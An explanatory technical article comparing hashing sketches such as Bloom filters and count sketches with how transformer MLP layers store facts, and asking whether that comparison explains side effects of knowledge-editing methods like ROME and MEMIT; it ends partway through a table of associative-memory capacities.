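# Do language models store facts like a hashing sketch, and does that explain the side effects of editing them?

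## Hashing sketches, factual recall and fact editing

A hashing sketch is a data structure that summarizes a large collection of items by letting different items share storage. This saves space but occasionally gives a wrong answer when two items are stored in the same place. Spell-checkers, databases and network routers have used hashing sketches for decades.

Language models also hold a great deal of information in limited space. A model can complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle", although its program contains no table of landmarks. The information is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers can change those weights so that the model names a different city, which they call knowledge editing. They have found that an edit can also change answers about subjects it was not meant to affect. One proposed explanation is that the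 weights work like a hashing sketch, where facts share storage, so changing one fact also affects others.

### Sketches

A hash function takes an item of any length, such as a web address, and returns a number in a fixed range. The same item always produces the same number, but otherwise the numbers look random, and two addresses that differ by one letter usually get unrelated numbers. A program can use the number as a storage location and find the data later by recomputing the number instead of searching. There are far more possible items than locations, so some items must share a location, which is called a collision. An ordinary hash table handles collisions by storing each item next to its data, so that a lookup can check whether it has found the right entry. A sketch doesn't store the items, so a lookup can't make this check.

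The simplest case is the Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom introduced in 1970 and which records only whether an item belongs to a set. *Network Applications of Bloom Filters* (Broder and Mitzenmacher, 2004) describes it as an array of $m$ bits, all initially 0, with $k$ hash functions that each map an item to one position in the array. Inserting an item sets the bits at its $k$ positions to 1, and querying an item reads the bits at those positions. If any of them is 0, the item was never inserted, so the filter gives no false negatives. If all of them are 1, the filter reports the item as present, but this can be a false positive because inserting other items may have set those bits.

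The false-positive rate follows from a short calculation. After $n$ insertions, $kn$ writes have fallen at random on $m$ positions, and a given bit has escaped all of them with probability $(1-1/m)^{kn}$, which is very nearly $e^{-kn/m}$. An item that never went in passes the test only if all $k$ of its positions hold a 1, so the rate is about

$$\left(1-e^{-kn/m}\right)^k.$$

Northwestern University's *Bloom filters* works through the example of a browser that must recognize ten million malicious web addresses of about 100 characters each. A full hash table would take about a gigabyte. A Bloom filter with 10 bits per address gives a false-positive rate near 10% with one hash function, and about 0.8% with seven. More hash functions give a query more chances to hit a 0, which shows that the address isn't in the set, but they also fill the array faster. The false-positive rate is lowest with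 $(m/n)\ln 2$ hash functions, where $m/n$ is the number of bits per address. Here that is 6.9, and half the bits are then 1.

Deletion is harder, because clearing the $k$ bits of an unwanted item may also clear a bit that another item uses, and a lookup for that other item then wrongly returns "absent". Broder and Mitzenmacher describe a fix, the counting Bloom filter, which replaces each bit with a small counter that goes up on insertion and down on deletion. Four bits per counter are enough for most uses.

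*An Improved Data Stream Summary* (Cormode and Muthukrishnan, 2003) introduced the count-min sketch, which estimates a count for each item in a data stream too long to tally exactly, such as the traffic on a network link. The sketch has several rows of counters, and each row has its own hash function, which assigns each item to one counter. When an item's count rises, the program adds the increase to the item's counter in every row. To estimate the count, it reads those counters and takes the smallest value. Each counter holds the item's true count plus the counts of any other items assigned to it. If counts are never negative, no reading is too low, so the smallest is the closest to the true count.

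A toy case with two rows of three counters shows how a change spreads. Suppose a stream has contained 5 cats, 3 dogs, 2 foxes and 7 owls, and the hash functions have placed them like this:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | cat + dog = 8 | fox = 2 | owl = 7 |
| Row 2 | dog = 3 | cat + fox = 7 | owl = 7 |

The estimate for cat is 7, the smaller of 8 and 7, which is 2 too high. The other three estimates are exact. Four more foxes then arrive. The fox counters rise to 6 and 11, and the fox estimate is correctly 6. The estimate for cat rises from 7 to 8, although no cat has appeared. Without the first row, it would have risen to 11. The estimates for dog and owl don't change.

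In general, a sketch with $w$ counters per row adds to each reading, on average, at most $1/w$ of the total of all counts. Cormode and Muthukrishnan set $w = \lceil e/\varepsilon\rceil$ and the number of rows to $\lceil \ln(1/\delta)\rceil$. By Markov's inequality, the contamination in one row reaches $e$ times its average with probability at most $1/e$, and every row has to fail before the minimum does. The estimate $\hat a_i$ of a true count $a_i$ therefore satisfies

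$$a_i \le \hat a_i \le a_i + \varepsilon \lVert a\rVert_1$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\lVert a\rVert_1$ is the total of all counts. For an error of 1% of the total and a 1% chance of exceeding it, the sketch needs 5 rows of 272 counters, however many different items the stream contains.

The count sketch, from Charikar, Chen and Farach-Colton, in *Finding Frequent Items in Data Streams*, adds a random sign. In each row every item has a second hash value, +1 or −1. The program multiplies by this sign when it adds to the counter and again when it reads. The item's own count survives, because the sign squared is 1, while a colliding item is as likely to push the reading down as up. The average error is then zero, but single readings err in both directions, and so the estimate is the median of the rows. In the toy example, four new foxes would shift the second row's reading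 for cat by 4 up or 4 down, depending on whether the two signs agree. With three rows, the median can absorb one spoiled reading and cannot absorb two. For a sketch with $b$ counters per row and enough rows, Charikar and colleagues bound the error, with high probability, by

$$8\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{q>k} n_q^2 / b},$$

where the sum runs over the squared counts of all items outside the $k$ most frequent. The bound requires at least $8k$ counters per row, so that most rows keep an item clear of the very frequent ones. Two count sketches with the same hash functions can also be added or subtracted cell by cell, because each cell is just a signed sum.

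A retrieval structure comes closer than any of these structures to what a language model does when it returns a city for the Space Needle. Dietzfelbinger and Pagh (2008), in *Succinct Data Structures for Retrieval and Approximate Membership*, define the task as building a structure from a set of keys, each with a value of $r$ bits, that returns the right value for every key in the set and may return any value for other keys. *Fast Succinct Retrieval and Approximate Membership using Ribbon* (2021) points out that a retrieval structure, unlike a dictionary, need not store the keys, which is why it can be so small.

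*What if we tried Less Power?* (2023) illustrates the idea with English first names and a single bit, 0 for John and 1 for Mary. A simple construction hashes each name to a random cell. If all the names in a cell have the same bit, the cell stores that bit. John and Peter can share a cell, for example, because both need a 0. If the bits differ, the cell stores a conflict mark, and its names go into a smaller fallback structure of the same type. Denser constructions combine the contents of several cells for each key (here, a name), and the builder finds those contents by solving a system of linear equations, with one or more equations per key. Each cell then helps encode the values of many keys, and no single cell holds the value of any of them.

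Unlike a count-min sketch, which can misreport items it has counted, a retrieval structure always returns the correct value for its own keys. But a query for a name outside the set returns a bit that looks like any other, so the output doesn't show whether the name is in the set. Dietzfelbinger and Pagh show that one can build a membership filter on top of a retrieval structure by storing a short fingerprint of each key as its value and comparing fingerprints at query time. An unknown key then passes only if its fingerprint happens to match the value returned.

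### How a transformer recalls a fact

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two updates and adds them to what is already there:

$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}.$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is a token's vector after layer $l$, $a^{(l)}$ comes from attention, and $m^{(l)}$ comes from a small network called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) or feed-forward layer. Because every update is an addition, information written early stays available to later layers, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Attention lets a token draw on the vectors of earlier tokens, while the MLP works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector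 into a score for every word in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the prediction.

In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) found an attention head in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, whose errors follow the Bloom-filter formula with a capacity of about 5 bits, though the fit rests on five data points. The head detects whether a word has already occurred in the current text, which is different from storing facts learned in training. Most research on how models store those facts looks at the MLP.

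An MLP layer multiplies its input $x$ by a first matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function $f$, and multiplies the result by a second matrix:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\, f(W_{\text{up}}\,x).$$

A common choice of $f$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The middle vector is usually four times as long as the input, and its entries are the layer's neurons. Daniely, Lazic and colleagues showed in *Sketching and Neural Networks* (2016) that a single ReLU neuron can carry out a Bloom-filter query. The neuron adds up the $t$ bits at an item's positions, subtracts $t-1$ and applies the ReLU, so it outputs 1 if every bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. That construction gives the network a ready-made sketch as input and sets the weights to match, so it proves that a network can read a sketch, but not that training would produce one.

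The reading of these layers as a memory goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. At the time most research concerned attention, although MLP layers held about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Geva and colleagues wrote the layer's output as a weighted sum,

$$\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i,$$

and treated each neuron as one memory. Its incoming weights $k_i$ are a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and its outgoing weights $v_i$ are a value that pushes the prediction towards certain words. To test this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, they sampled 160 neurons and collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, such as fragments about television shows or fragments that end in a range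 of times. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top word matched the word that followed the neuron's strongest fragment up to 3.5% of the time, which is low in absolute terms but far above the 0.0004% that chance would give.

The same experiments are evidence against the idea that each neuron stores one fact. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word differed from the top word of every value in it, so the prediction came from the sum of the values.

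*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents the layer as a module that makes keys from its input and adds up the corresponding values. However, there are two versions of this idea, which use "key" and "value" differently. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, call Geva's version the per-neuron view. In the per-layer view, which editing methods use, the key is the whole vector of neuron activations, $f(W_{\text{up}}x)$, and the value is the vector that $W_{\text{down}}$ returns for it. A key is then a point in a continuous space, so there is no limit to how many the layer can receive. The matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ acts as an associative memory, an idea from the early 1970s. It stores pairs of keys and values as a sum, and multiplying it by a key gives back roughly the right value.

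Sharing arises because a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, so any more must overlap. In superposition, a network represents more things than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also requires that some decoder can still read each item back to a stated accuracy. The paper covers features, which are properties of the input such as "is written in French", but the geometry is the same for stored facts.

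The extreme case of overlap is two features sharing one dimension, where one pushes a single number up and the other pushes it down. If the two rarely occur together, the sign shows which is present, and a ReLU applied to the number or to its negative recovers that feature's strength. Shi and colleagues report that, as the features become rarer, the variance this decoder leaves unexplained shrinks towards zero, whereas every linear decoder leaves at least half of it unexplained. Overlap is thus a graded version of a collision, and its harm depends on how often the overlapping items are active together and on how they are read out.

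The usual account of where a language model recalls a fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle, comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022). In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, they used a method they named causal tracing. They first ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a factual prompt and saved all its internal vectors. They then ran it again with random noise on the subject's tokens, which usually spoils the answer. In a third run, they kept the noise but put back one saved vector at a time to find which ones could restore the answer on their own.

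Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the MLP layers' contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention, though attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLP layers in the middle of the network take in a vector that identifies the subject and add stored properties to it, and that attention in later layers then carries the relevant property to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

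The layer that tracing picks out is less stable than the averages suggest. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three wordings of the prompt and got layers 16, 12 and 20. Two wordings for the Space Needle gave layers 18 and 14. These examples show that tracing can pick out different layers for the same fact, but they are too few to show how often this happens. GPT-2 XL is also very small and old compared with the models of 2026, although it is still often used in this kind of research.

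### Changing a fact

If a middle MLP layer is a memory addressed by keys, it should be possible to write to it. Meng and colleagues tested this with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method with three steps. One example is an edit that makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris.

ROME first computes a key for the subject. It runs the model on the words "Space Needle" after each of 50 short random texts, records the neuron activations of one chosen MLP layer at the last token of the name, and averages them so that the key depends less on the preceding words. The resulting key, $k_*$, identifies only the subject, so facts about the building's city, height and architect all share it.

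The second step finds a new value, still without changing any weights. ROME uses gradient descent, which improves a vector in small steps, to search for an output $v_*$ that would make the model complete the prompt with "Paris" if the layer produced it at that token. The new value replaces everything the layer used to return for this subject, so a second term in the search keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to what it was.

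The third step writes the pair into $W_{\text{down}}$. ROME requires the new matrix to return exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$ and, subject to that, to disturb the other stored pairs as little as possible in the least-squares sense. The solution is

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}.$$

The matrix $C$ summarizes which directions are common among the layer's keys, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text, and $\Lambda$ is the difference between the new value and the one the layer currently returns, scaled to fit. The added term is a rank-one matrix, which is the product of one column and one row, as *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains. Multiplying an incoming key by the row gives a score for how closely it resembles the edited key, with a correction for directions that many keys share. The layer then adds the column, multiplied by that score, to its output. A key that scores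 zero keeps its old value, and any other key receives some share of the change meant for the Space Needle.

This algebra doesn't require a transformer, because any linear map can serve as an associative memory. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to Mamba, which has no attention. ROME writes to a layer fixed in advance for each model, rather than locating each fact separately as the phrase "locate, then edit" implies. The layer is chosen using tracing results averaged over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) notes that the default for the open model GPT-J is the sixth layer.

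MEMIT, a successor from largely the same group, writes many facts at once and spreads them over several neighbouring MLP layers. For each fact, it searches for a target vector at the last of these layers. It then changes each layer's $W_{\text{down}}$ in order, so that each layer adds part of the change still needed to reach the target. Each update solves a least-squares problem that balances fitting the new pairs against preserving the outputs for keys from ordinary text, so MEMIT approximates the new values, whereas ROME enforces one exactly. Benz and colleagues class both as locate-then-edit methods. The alternatives include hyper-networks, which are auxiliary networks trained to predict a suitable weight change, and methods that keep the edits in an external codebook.

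Researchers judge an edit by three scores. Efficacy measures success on the edited prompt, generalization measures success on rewordings of it, and specificity measures how well the edit preserves answers that should stay the same. The names of these scores and the way they are calculated vary. For example, Meng and colleagues use "paraphrase" for generalization in their results.

One common benchmark is zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction). In the version that Meng and colleagues used, each of 10,000 records holds a factual statement, a paraphrase of it and one unrelated fact, and an answer counts as correct only if it is the model's top prediction. ROME reached 99.8% efficacy on GPT-2 XL, and ordinary fine-tuning of one layer on the single new example reached 99.6%, so efficacy hardly distinguishes a careful method from a crude one. Specificity on zsRE is also a weak measure, because GPT-2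 XL answered only 24.2% of the unrelated questions correctly before any edit, and an edit could change its wrong answers to the rest without lowering the score.

Meng and colleagues built a harder benchmark, CounterFact, in which the new answer is always false, so that a model cannot have learned it beforehand. An edit that moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris counts as effective if the model then gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Seattle", and as general if it does the same on paraphrases. The edit counts as specific if the model still gives "Seattle" the higher probability for neighbours, which are other subjects with the same true answer, such as other Seattle landmarks. Neighbours are a sensible place to look for damage, because similar subjects are likely to have similar keys. But the test is lenient, because the probability of "Seattle" for a neighbour can fall by more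 than half and still pass if "Paris" remains less likely, and the test does not detect a shift towards a third city.

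## What the sketch hypothesis says and what it predicts

If language models stored facts like an ordinary hashing sketch, an edit would be no more likely to affect the neighbours that CounterFact checks than any other subject. A hash function ignores meaning, so editing a fact about the Space Needle would be as likely to change the model's answers about a Polish poet as its answers about another Seattle landmark. But the sketch hypothesis has stronger and weaker versions, and evidence against one does not necessarily rule out the others.

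In the literal version, the model scatters its keys as a random hash function would, so two facts share storage by chance, whatever they are about. The closest published proposal is the "hash and lookup" hypothesis, which researchers at Google DeepMind tested on the names of athletes. A model first represents a two-word name roughly as the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. A neuron that responds to these sums for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, both basketball players, must also respond to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, because both pairs combine the same four parts. Early layers could avoid this by giving each full name a new vector, nearly at right angles to all the others, and later layers could then look up the athlete's sport.

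The linear version has no cells and no hash function. The layer stores facts as a sum in one matrix, $W=\sum_j v_j k_j^{\top}$, where $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of fact $j$, and the keys point in nearly random directions. For keys of length 1, looking up fact $i$ gives

$$Wk_i = v_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(k_j\cdot k_i)\,v_j.$$

The first term is the right value. The rest is crosstalk, which comes from the other stored facts. Random directions in a large space are almost at right angles to each other, so each overlap $k_j\cdot k_i$ is tiny, but every other stored fact contributes one.

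The weak version is only that facts share storage and some information gets lost. Almost any compressed memory fits this description, so evidence for it isn't evidence for hashing. The weak version rules out little more than a model that stores every fact separately.

### A count sketch is a random projection

The literal and linear versions are closer than they look, because a count sketch is itself a matrix. In the first row of the earlier toy sketch, cat and dog shared a cell, while fox and owl had cells of their own. With random signs of +1 for cat and fox and −1 for dog and owl, that row of the sketch computes

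$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5\\3\\2\\7\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\2\\-7\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each column belongs to one animal and has a single nonzero entry, in the row for that animal's cell. Multiplying the result by the transposed matrix gives estimated counts of 2, −2, 2 and 7. The estimates for fox and owl are exact, while those for cat and dog are each too low by the other's count.

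*Random Projection in Deep Neural Networks* (Wójcik, 2018) discusses this matrix alongside others with dense columns of Gaussian numbers or random signs. All are random projections, which map long vectors to short ones while roughly preserving the distances between them. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, $n$ points need only on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}\log n$ dimensions to keep their distances within a factor of $1\pm\varepsilon$, regardless of how many dimensions they started with.

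Sparse and dense columns spread errors differently. In one row of $b$ cells, two items collide with probability $1/b$. Their columns overlap completely if they collide and not at all otherwise. Two dense columns of $b$ random signs, scaled to length 1, nearly always overlap a little, typically by $1/\sqrt b$. The mean squared overlap is $1/b$ in both cases, so measuring average squared error can't distinguish the literal version from the linear one. To tell them apart, a measurement has to show whether a few facts have large errors or all of them have small ones.

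*Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2023) connects these matrices to several older kinds of memory. A vector symbolic architecture represents each symbol by a random high-dimensional vector, and a set of symbols by the sum of their vectors. This sum is $Pa$, where the columns of $P$ are the symbols' vectors and $a$ has a 1 for each symbol in the set and a 0 for every other symbol. If every entry of $P$ is a random sign, $Pa$ is a linear sketch. If each column instead has a few 1s and 0s elsewhere, $Pa$ is a counting Bloom filter, and capping its entries at 1 gives an ordinary Bloom filter.

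These architectures can also store key-value pairs by "binding" two vectors into one that resembles neither. If the binding operation is the outer product $vk^{\top}$, the sum of the bound pairs is the matrix $W$ of the linear version. $W$, written as one long vector, is a projection of an enormous table that has a 1 for every stored pair and a 0 for every other possible pair. The score of a candidate value $v$ for a key $k$ is $v^{\top}Wk$. Computing it means multiplying the stored numbers by the column for that pair, which is also how an item is read from the count sketch.

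In a Hopfield network, an early neural model of memory, each vector serves as its own key. The weight matrix is the sum of each stored vector's outer product with itself, with the diagonal set to zero. Clarkson and colleagues also analyse a variant that multiplies each outer product by a random sign before adding it, as a count sketch does with its counts.

### From one edit to many

If an edit adds a change $\delta$ to the value of one key $k_*$, the value retrieved for a fact with key $k$ changes by $\delta\,(k_*\cdot k)$. An MLP layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, and random keys with that many entries overlap by about $1/\sqrt{6400}$, or 1/80. In the linear version, the edit would therefore shift every other fact by about 1% of the intended change, which would rarely alter an answer. If a single edit visibly changes other answers, the keys of those facts must overlap with the edited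 key far more than random keys would.

In a literal hash table with 6,400 cells and one hash function, the same edit would leave almost every fact unchanged and change about one in 6,400 completely. In the linear version, random crosstalk from different edits partly cancels, so it grows with the square root of the number of edits. After 64 unrelated edits of similar size, the linear version predicts that a typical fact has moved by a tenth of a full edit, while the literal version predicts that 1% of facts have changed completely and the rest not at all. After 6,400 edits, the typical shift in the linear memory is as large as a full edit, and about 63% of facts in the hash table have been changed completely at least once.

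Storing more facts also increases crosstalk, which grows as $\sqrt{n/d}$ for $n$ facts and keys of length $d$. The model's answer changes only when a wrong word's score overtakes the right word's score. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the gap between the two scores the decoding margin. Crosstalk can use up most of this margin without changing the answer, and one more edit can then flip it. A fact may therefore seem to fail suddenly even though the crosstalk has grown gradually.

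Across many facts, the share of right answers should fall smoothly. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, tested this on pairs of symbols that a small Mamba model reads in its prompt and must then recall. Mamba holds such pairs in a running memory, separate from its trained weights, but this memory is also a sum of outer products. For a memory of $N\times D$ numbers, $N_f$ facts and a vocabulary of $V$ symbols, they derive a recall probability of about

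$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{ND/N_f}-\sqrt{2\ln V}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 1,024 symbols, the formula implies that a memory with 98% recall would drop to about half if it had to hold 2.4 times as many facts, and to 2% with 12 times as many. Simplified Mamba models followed the predicted curve closely, and the full model did so after the researchers adjusted one constant.

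The two versions also differ in how much redundancy helps. In a count-min sketch, extra rows make failure exponentially less likely. A linear memory adds its copies together, so with $L$ independent copies the crosstalk falls by a factor of $\sqrt L$ relative to the right value, which is no better than one memory $L$ times as large. Koren and colleagues found this pattern in Mamba, where recall depended only on the number of layers multiplied by the state size of each. Using several heads helped only in the design that enlarged the effective state.

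A nonlinear reader can recover more information from redundant hashes than a linear one can. In *Superbloom*, Anderson, Huang and colleagues (2020) replaced each of millions of Wikipedia page names with several hashed tokens, then trained a transformer to predict missing links on the pages. In their main experiment, 50 pages shared each token. The model learned to resolve the ambiguity from the other links on the page, and using twelve layers instead of one helped more with hashing than without it.

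The versions also differ on questions about things the model never stored. A literal hash table without stored keys would return another item's value at full strength. The linear version would return only crosstalk, which is weak unless the memory is nearly full.

### When similar facts share storage

Locality-sensitive hashing, a technique for finding similar items quickly, uses hash functions designed to make similar items likely to collide. One common scheme cuts the space with random planes through the origin, and the hash records which side of each plane a vector is on. Two vectors at an angle $\theta$ (in radians) are on the same side of a plane with probability $1-\theta/\pi$. With 16 planes, they get the same hash 40% of the time if they are 10 degrees apart, 5% of the time at 30 degrees, and about once in 65,000 at right angles.

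Random projections preserve similarity too, which is why Koren and colleagues describe the projections that Mamba learns as similarity-preserving hashes. The symbols in their task were unrelated, so their keys were nearly orthogonal. Seattle landmarks probably have similar vectors when they reach an MLP layer, so a random projection would give them overlapping keys. Damage that falls mainly on neighbours is therefore evidence against the literal version of the hypothesis, but it fits similarity-preserving hashing well.

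It also fits a rival account, in which the model arranges entities on a learned map. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained models to memorize which points in a network are directly connected. The positions the models learned for the points also reflected longer routes, including routes between points that never appeared together in training. Locality-sensitive hashing only preserves similarities already in its input, whereas this kind of memory produces new ones from the facts. They suggest that such interdependence between facts may limit editing.

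Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, observed such a limit in a small transformer that had learned 2,048 entities arranged in rings. Edits distorted the rings more when they moved an entity farther from its old place. A learned map predicts this, but the result doesn't rule out a linear memory, because damage in a linear memory is proportional to the change $\delta$, and a more distant target may require a larger $\delta$.

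### Dedicated neurons and faulty edits

If each fact had its own neuron, there would be no crosstalk, and a careful edit would have no side effects. The Google DeepMind researchers found a neuron that comes close to being dedicated to one category, baseball players. Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, it responded more strongly to the baseball player 89% of the time. But it responded to many different players, and also to unrelated text such as the Wikipedia heading "External Links".

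*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* gives the neuron view some support. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that individual neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into simpler parts. But even when a computation uses only a few neurons, each of them can also serve other facts.

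Another possibility is that the model stores facts well enough and the editing method does the damage. Garcia and colleagues worked with a one-layer transformer that stored who wrote which books. Instead of patching its MLP, they replaced it with a new one trained on a revised list of facts. With 10% of the facts changed, the swap scored 0.999 on a combined measure of efficacy, generalization and specificity. AlphaEdit, an editing method designed to protect other facts, scored 0.550. The network could therefore hold the revised facts without side effects, and the damage came from altering existing weights. But nobody has a full list of the facts in a pretrained model's MLP, so the swap isn't practical there.

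The table summarizes what each account predicts.

| Account | Facts that an edit disturbs | Error as stored facts or edits accumulate | Onset of failure | Things never stored | More hashes, layers or heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal hashing | A few random ones, strongly | More facts take a full hit | Sudden for each fact | Another item's value at full strength | Failure becomes exponentially rarer |
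| Linear, with random keys | All, very slightly | Grows with the square root of the number | Gradual crosstalk, then a flipped answer | Weak mixture of stored values | Same as one larger memory |
| Lossy and shared (weak) | Some | Grows at an unspecified rate | Unspecified | Some false answers | Unspecified |
| Learned map | Related ones, more after a large move | Worst where edits cluster | Related facts fail together | Answers borrowed from similar things | Unspecified |
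| One neuron per fact | None | None until neurons run out | Sudden, at capacity | No neuron responds | No crosstalk to reduce |
| Faulty editing method | Depends on the method | Grows with edits only | Depends on the method | No prediction before an edit | Depends on where the method writes |

### Where the analogy breaks

A sketch's error bounds depend on choosing the hash function at random, without looking at the data, but a network learns its keys from the data. Google DeepMind's tests show the effect of this difference in five MLP layers extracted from a pretrained model, which together matched athletes to one of three sports with 86% accuracy. A simple classifier reading the sport from each layer's output improved fairly steadily from layer to layer, with the largest jump between layers 4 and 5. Known names also produced larger outputs than unknown combinations of first name and surname.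 If the early layers only hashed names, the classifier couldn't read the sport from their output, and they would treat known and unknown names alike.

These results rule out hashing that ignores the data. Partial hashing remains possible, because most of the layers went 60% to 70% of the way towards breaking the additive structure of names. The researchers found this looser version extremely hard to falsify.

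Training can improve a real sketch. When Wójcik used random projections as the first layer of networks for data with millions of dimensions, a count-sketch matrix with trainable weights gave the best results.

Training also sets all the weights together, whereas a sketch adds each item independently. Training can therefore cancel crosstalk between stored facts, much as the builder of a retrieval structure solves the equations for all keys at once. If the keys are linearly independent, which requires at least as many neurons as facts, some matrix returns every value exactly, however much the keys overlap. Even then, a later edit that doesn't correct for this overlap can change the values returned for every key that overlaps with the edited one.

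Nor is it evidence for hashing that one can write an MLP layer as a sum of stored facts. Garcia and colleagues prove that this is possible for essentially any MLP, after a correction for correlations among its neurons that resembles ROME's use of $C$. What matters is whether the overlaps look random. For $F$ facts and $m$ neurons, they measure this by

$$P_{\text{key}}=\sqrt{\frac{\max_i\sum_{t\neq i}K_{it}^2}{F/m}},$$

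where $K_{it}$ is the overlap between the neuron activations for facts $i$ and $t$. The numerator describes the most crowded fact, and the denominator is the level expected of random keys. A value near 1 fits the linear version, while a much larger value means that at least one fact shares its directions with others far more than chance would produce.

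## How a weight matrix stores more facts than it has dimensions

In the linear version of the hypothesis, looking up a fact returns its value plus crosstalk from every other stored fact. With enough facts, the crosstalk vector becomes longer than the value vector. The lookup can still give the right answer because the model compares the output with a fixed list of possible answers and picks the best match, which doesn't require recovering the value exactly.

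### Signal and crosstalk

Suppose a $d\times d$ matrix $W=\sum_j v_j k_j^{\top}$ stores $n$ facts, whose keys and values are all random vectors of length 1. The score of a candidate answer $v_a$ for the key $k_i$ is

$$v_a^{\top}Wk_i=\sum_j (v_a\cdot v_j)(k_j\cdot k_i).$$

For the right answer, $a=i$, the term with $j=i$ equals 1. This is the signal. Every other term is a product of two overlaps, one between values and one between keys. Each overlap is typically about $1/\sqrt d$, so each product is about $1/d$. The signs are random, so $n$ such terms add up to only about $\sqrt n/d$. A wrong answer gets crosstalk of about the same size and no signal. (Two of its terms contain only one small overlap, but they hardly matter once $n$ is much larger than $d$.)

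The crosstalk vector has a length of about $\sqrt{n/d}$, but it points in a nearly random direction, so only about $1/\sqrt d$ of that length lies along any one answer. With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 facts, for example, the crosstalk vector is about three times as long as the right value. The right answer still scores about 1 and the wrong answers about 0, each give or take 0.1, and the highest wrong answer reaches about 0.4. Orthogonal keys would produce no crosstalk, but a space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 of them.

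Teuvo Kohonen described this sum of outer products in 1972 as a correlation matrix memory, and James Anderson published a related model the same year. David Willshaw and others had published a binary version in 1969, in which each weight is a switch that any stored pair can turn on, much like a bit in a Bloom filter. John Hopfield's 1982 network restores stored patterns from damaged copies. It can hold only a number of patterns proportional to $d$, because it has to reproduce every entry of a pattern.

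Choosing from a fixed list is easier than reproducing a pattern, so the capacity rises from about $d$ to about $d^2$. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that the plain sum of outer products can store about $d^2$ facts, up to powers of $\log n$, if the keys are random, but at most $d$ if they are orthogonal.

Nichani and colleagues' proof for a single matrix requires every fact to have a different answer, which is unrealistic for facts such as the city a landmark is in. If thousands of subjects share the answer "Paris", their keys all multiply the same value. Any overlap between those keys and the query's key then counts entirely toward "Paris" instead of spreading over many answers. They note that the matrix's capacity can then fall to about $d$.

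### The exact limit

A lookup fails when the highest wrong score overtakes the right one. The largest of $n$ random scores is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ times their typical size, which here makes $\sqrt{2n\ln n}/d$. Setting this equal to the signal, 1, gives

$$d^2=2n\ln n.$$

*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves that this rough estimate is the exact limit as the memory grows, for keys and values with independent Gaussian entries. A matrix that returns the right answer for every key almost certainly exists if $d^2$ exceeds $2n\ln n$ by any fixed percentage, and almost certainly does not if $d^2$ falls short by any fixed percentage.

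The plain sum doesn't reach this limit. Near it, the plain sum retrieves most facts correctly but gets a few wrong, because the right answer happens to score unusually low while a wrong one scores unusually high. It gets every fact right only when $d^2$ exceeds about $8n\ln n$. Barnfield and colleagues construct a better matrix by reserving a small share of the dimensions and storing all the facts in the rest. They then use the reserved dimensions to strengthen only the facts whose margins are too small. Simple retrieval structures have a similar fallback for keys that conflict.

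In the proof that no $W$ can store more facts than the limit, each comparison between a right answer and a wrong one is a linear inequality in the entries of $W$. With too many facts, some positive combination of these inequalities adds up to $0>0$, so they can't all hold.

A vector length of 4,096 is common in models with about seven billion parameters. For a matrix of that size, the formulas give these capacities:

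| Keys | Requirement | Facts stored |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | Every answer right | 4,096 |
| Random, plain sum | Every answer right | About 174,000 |
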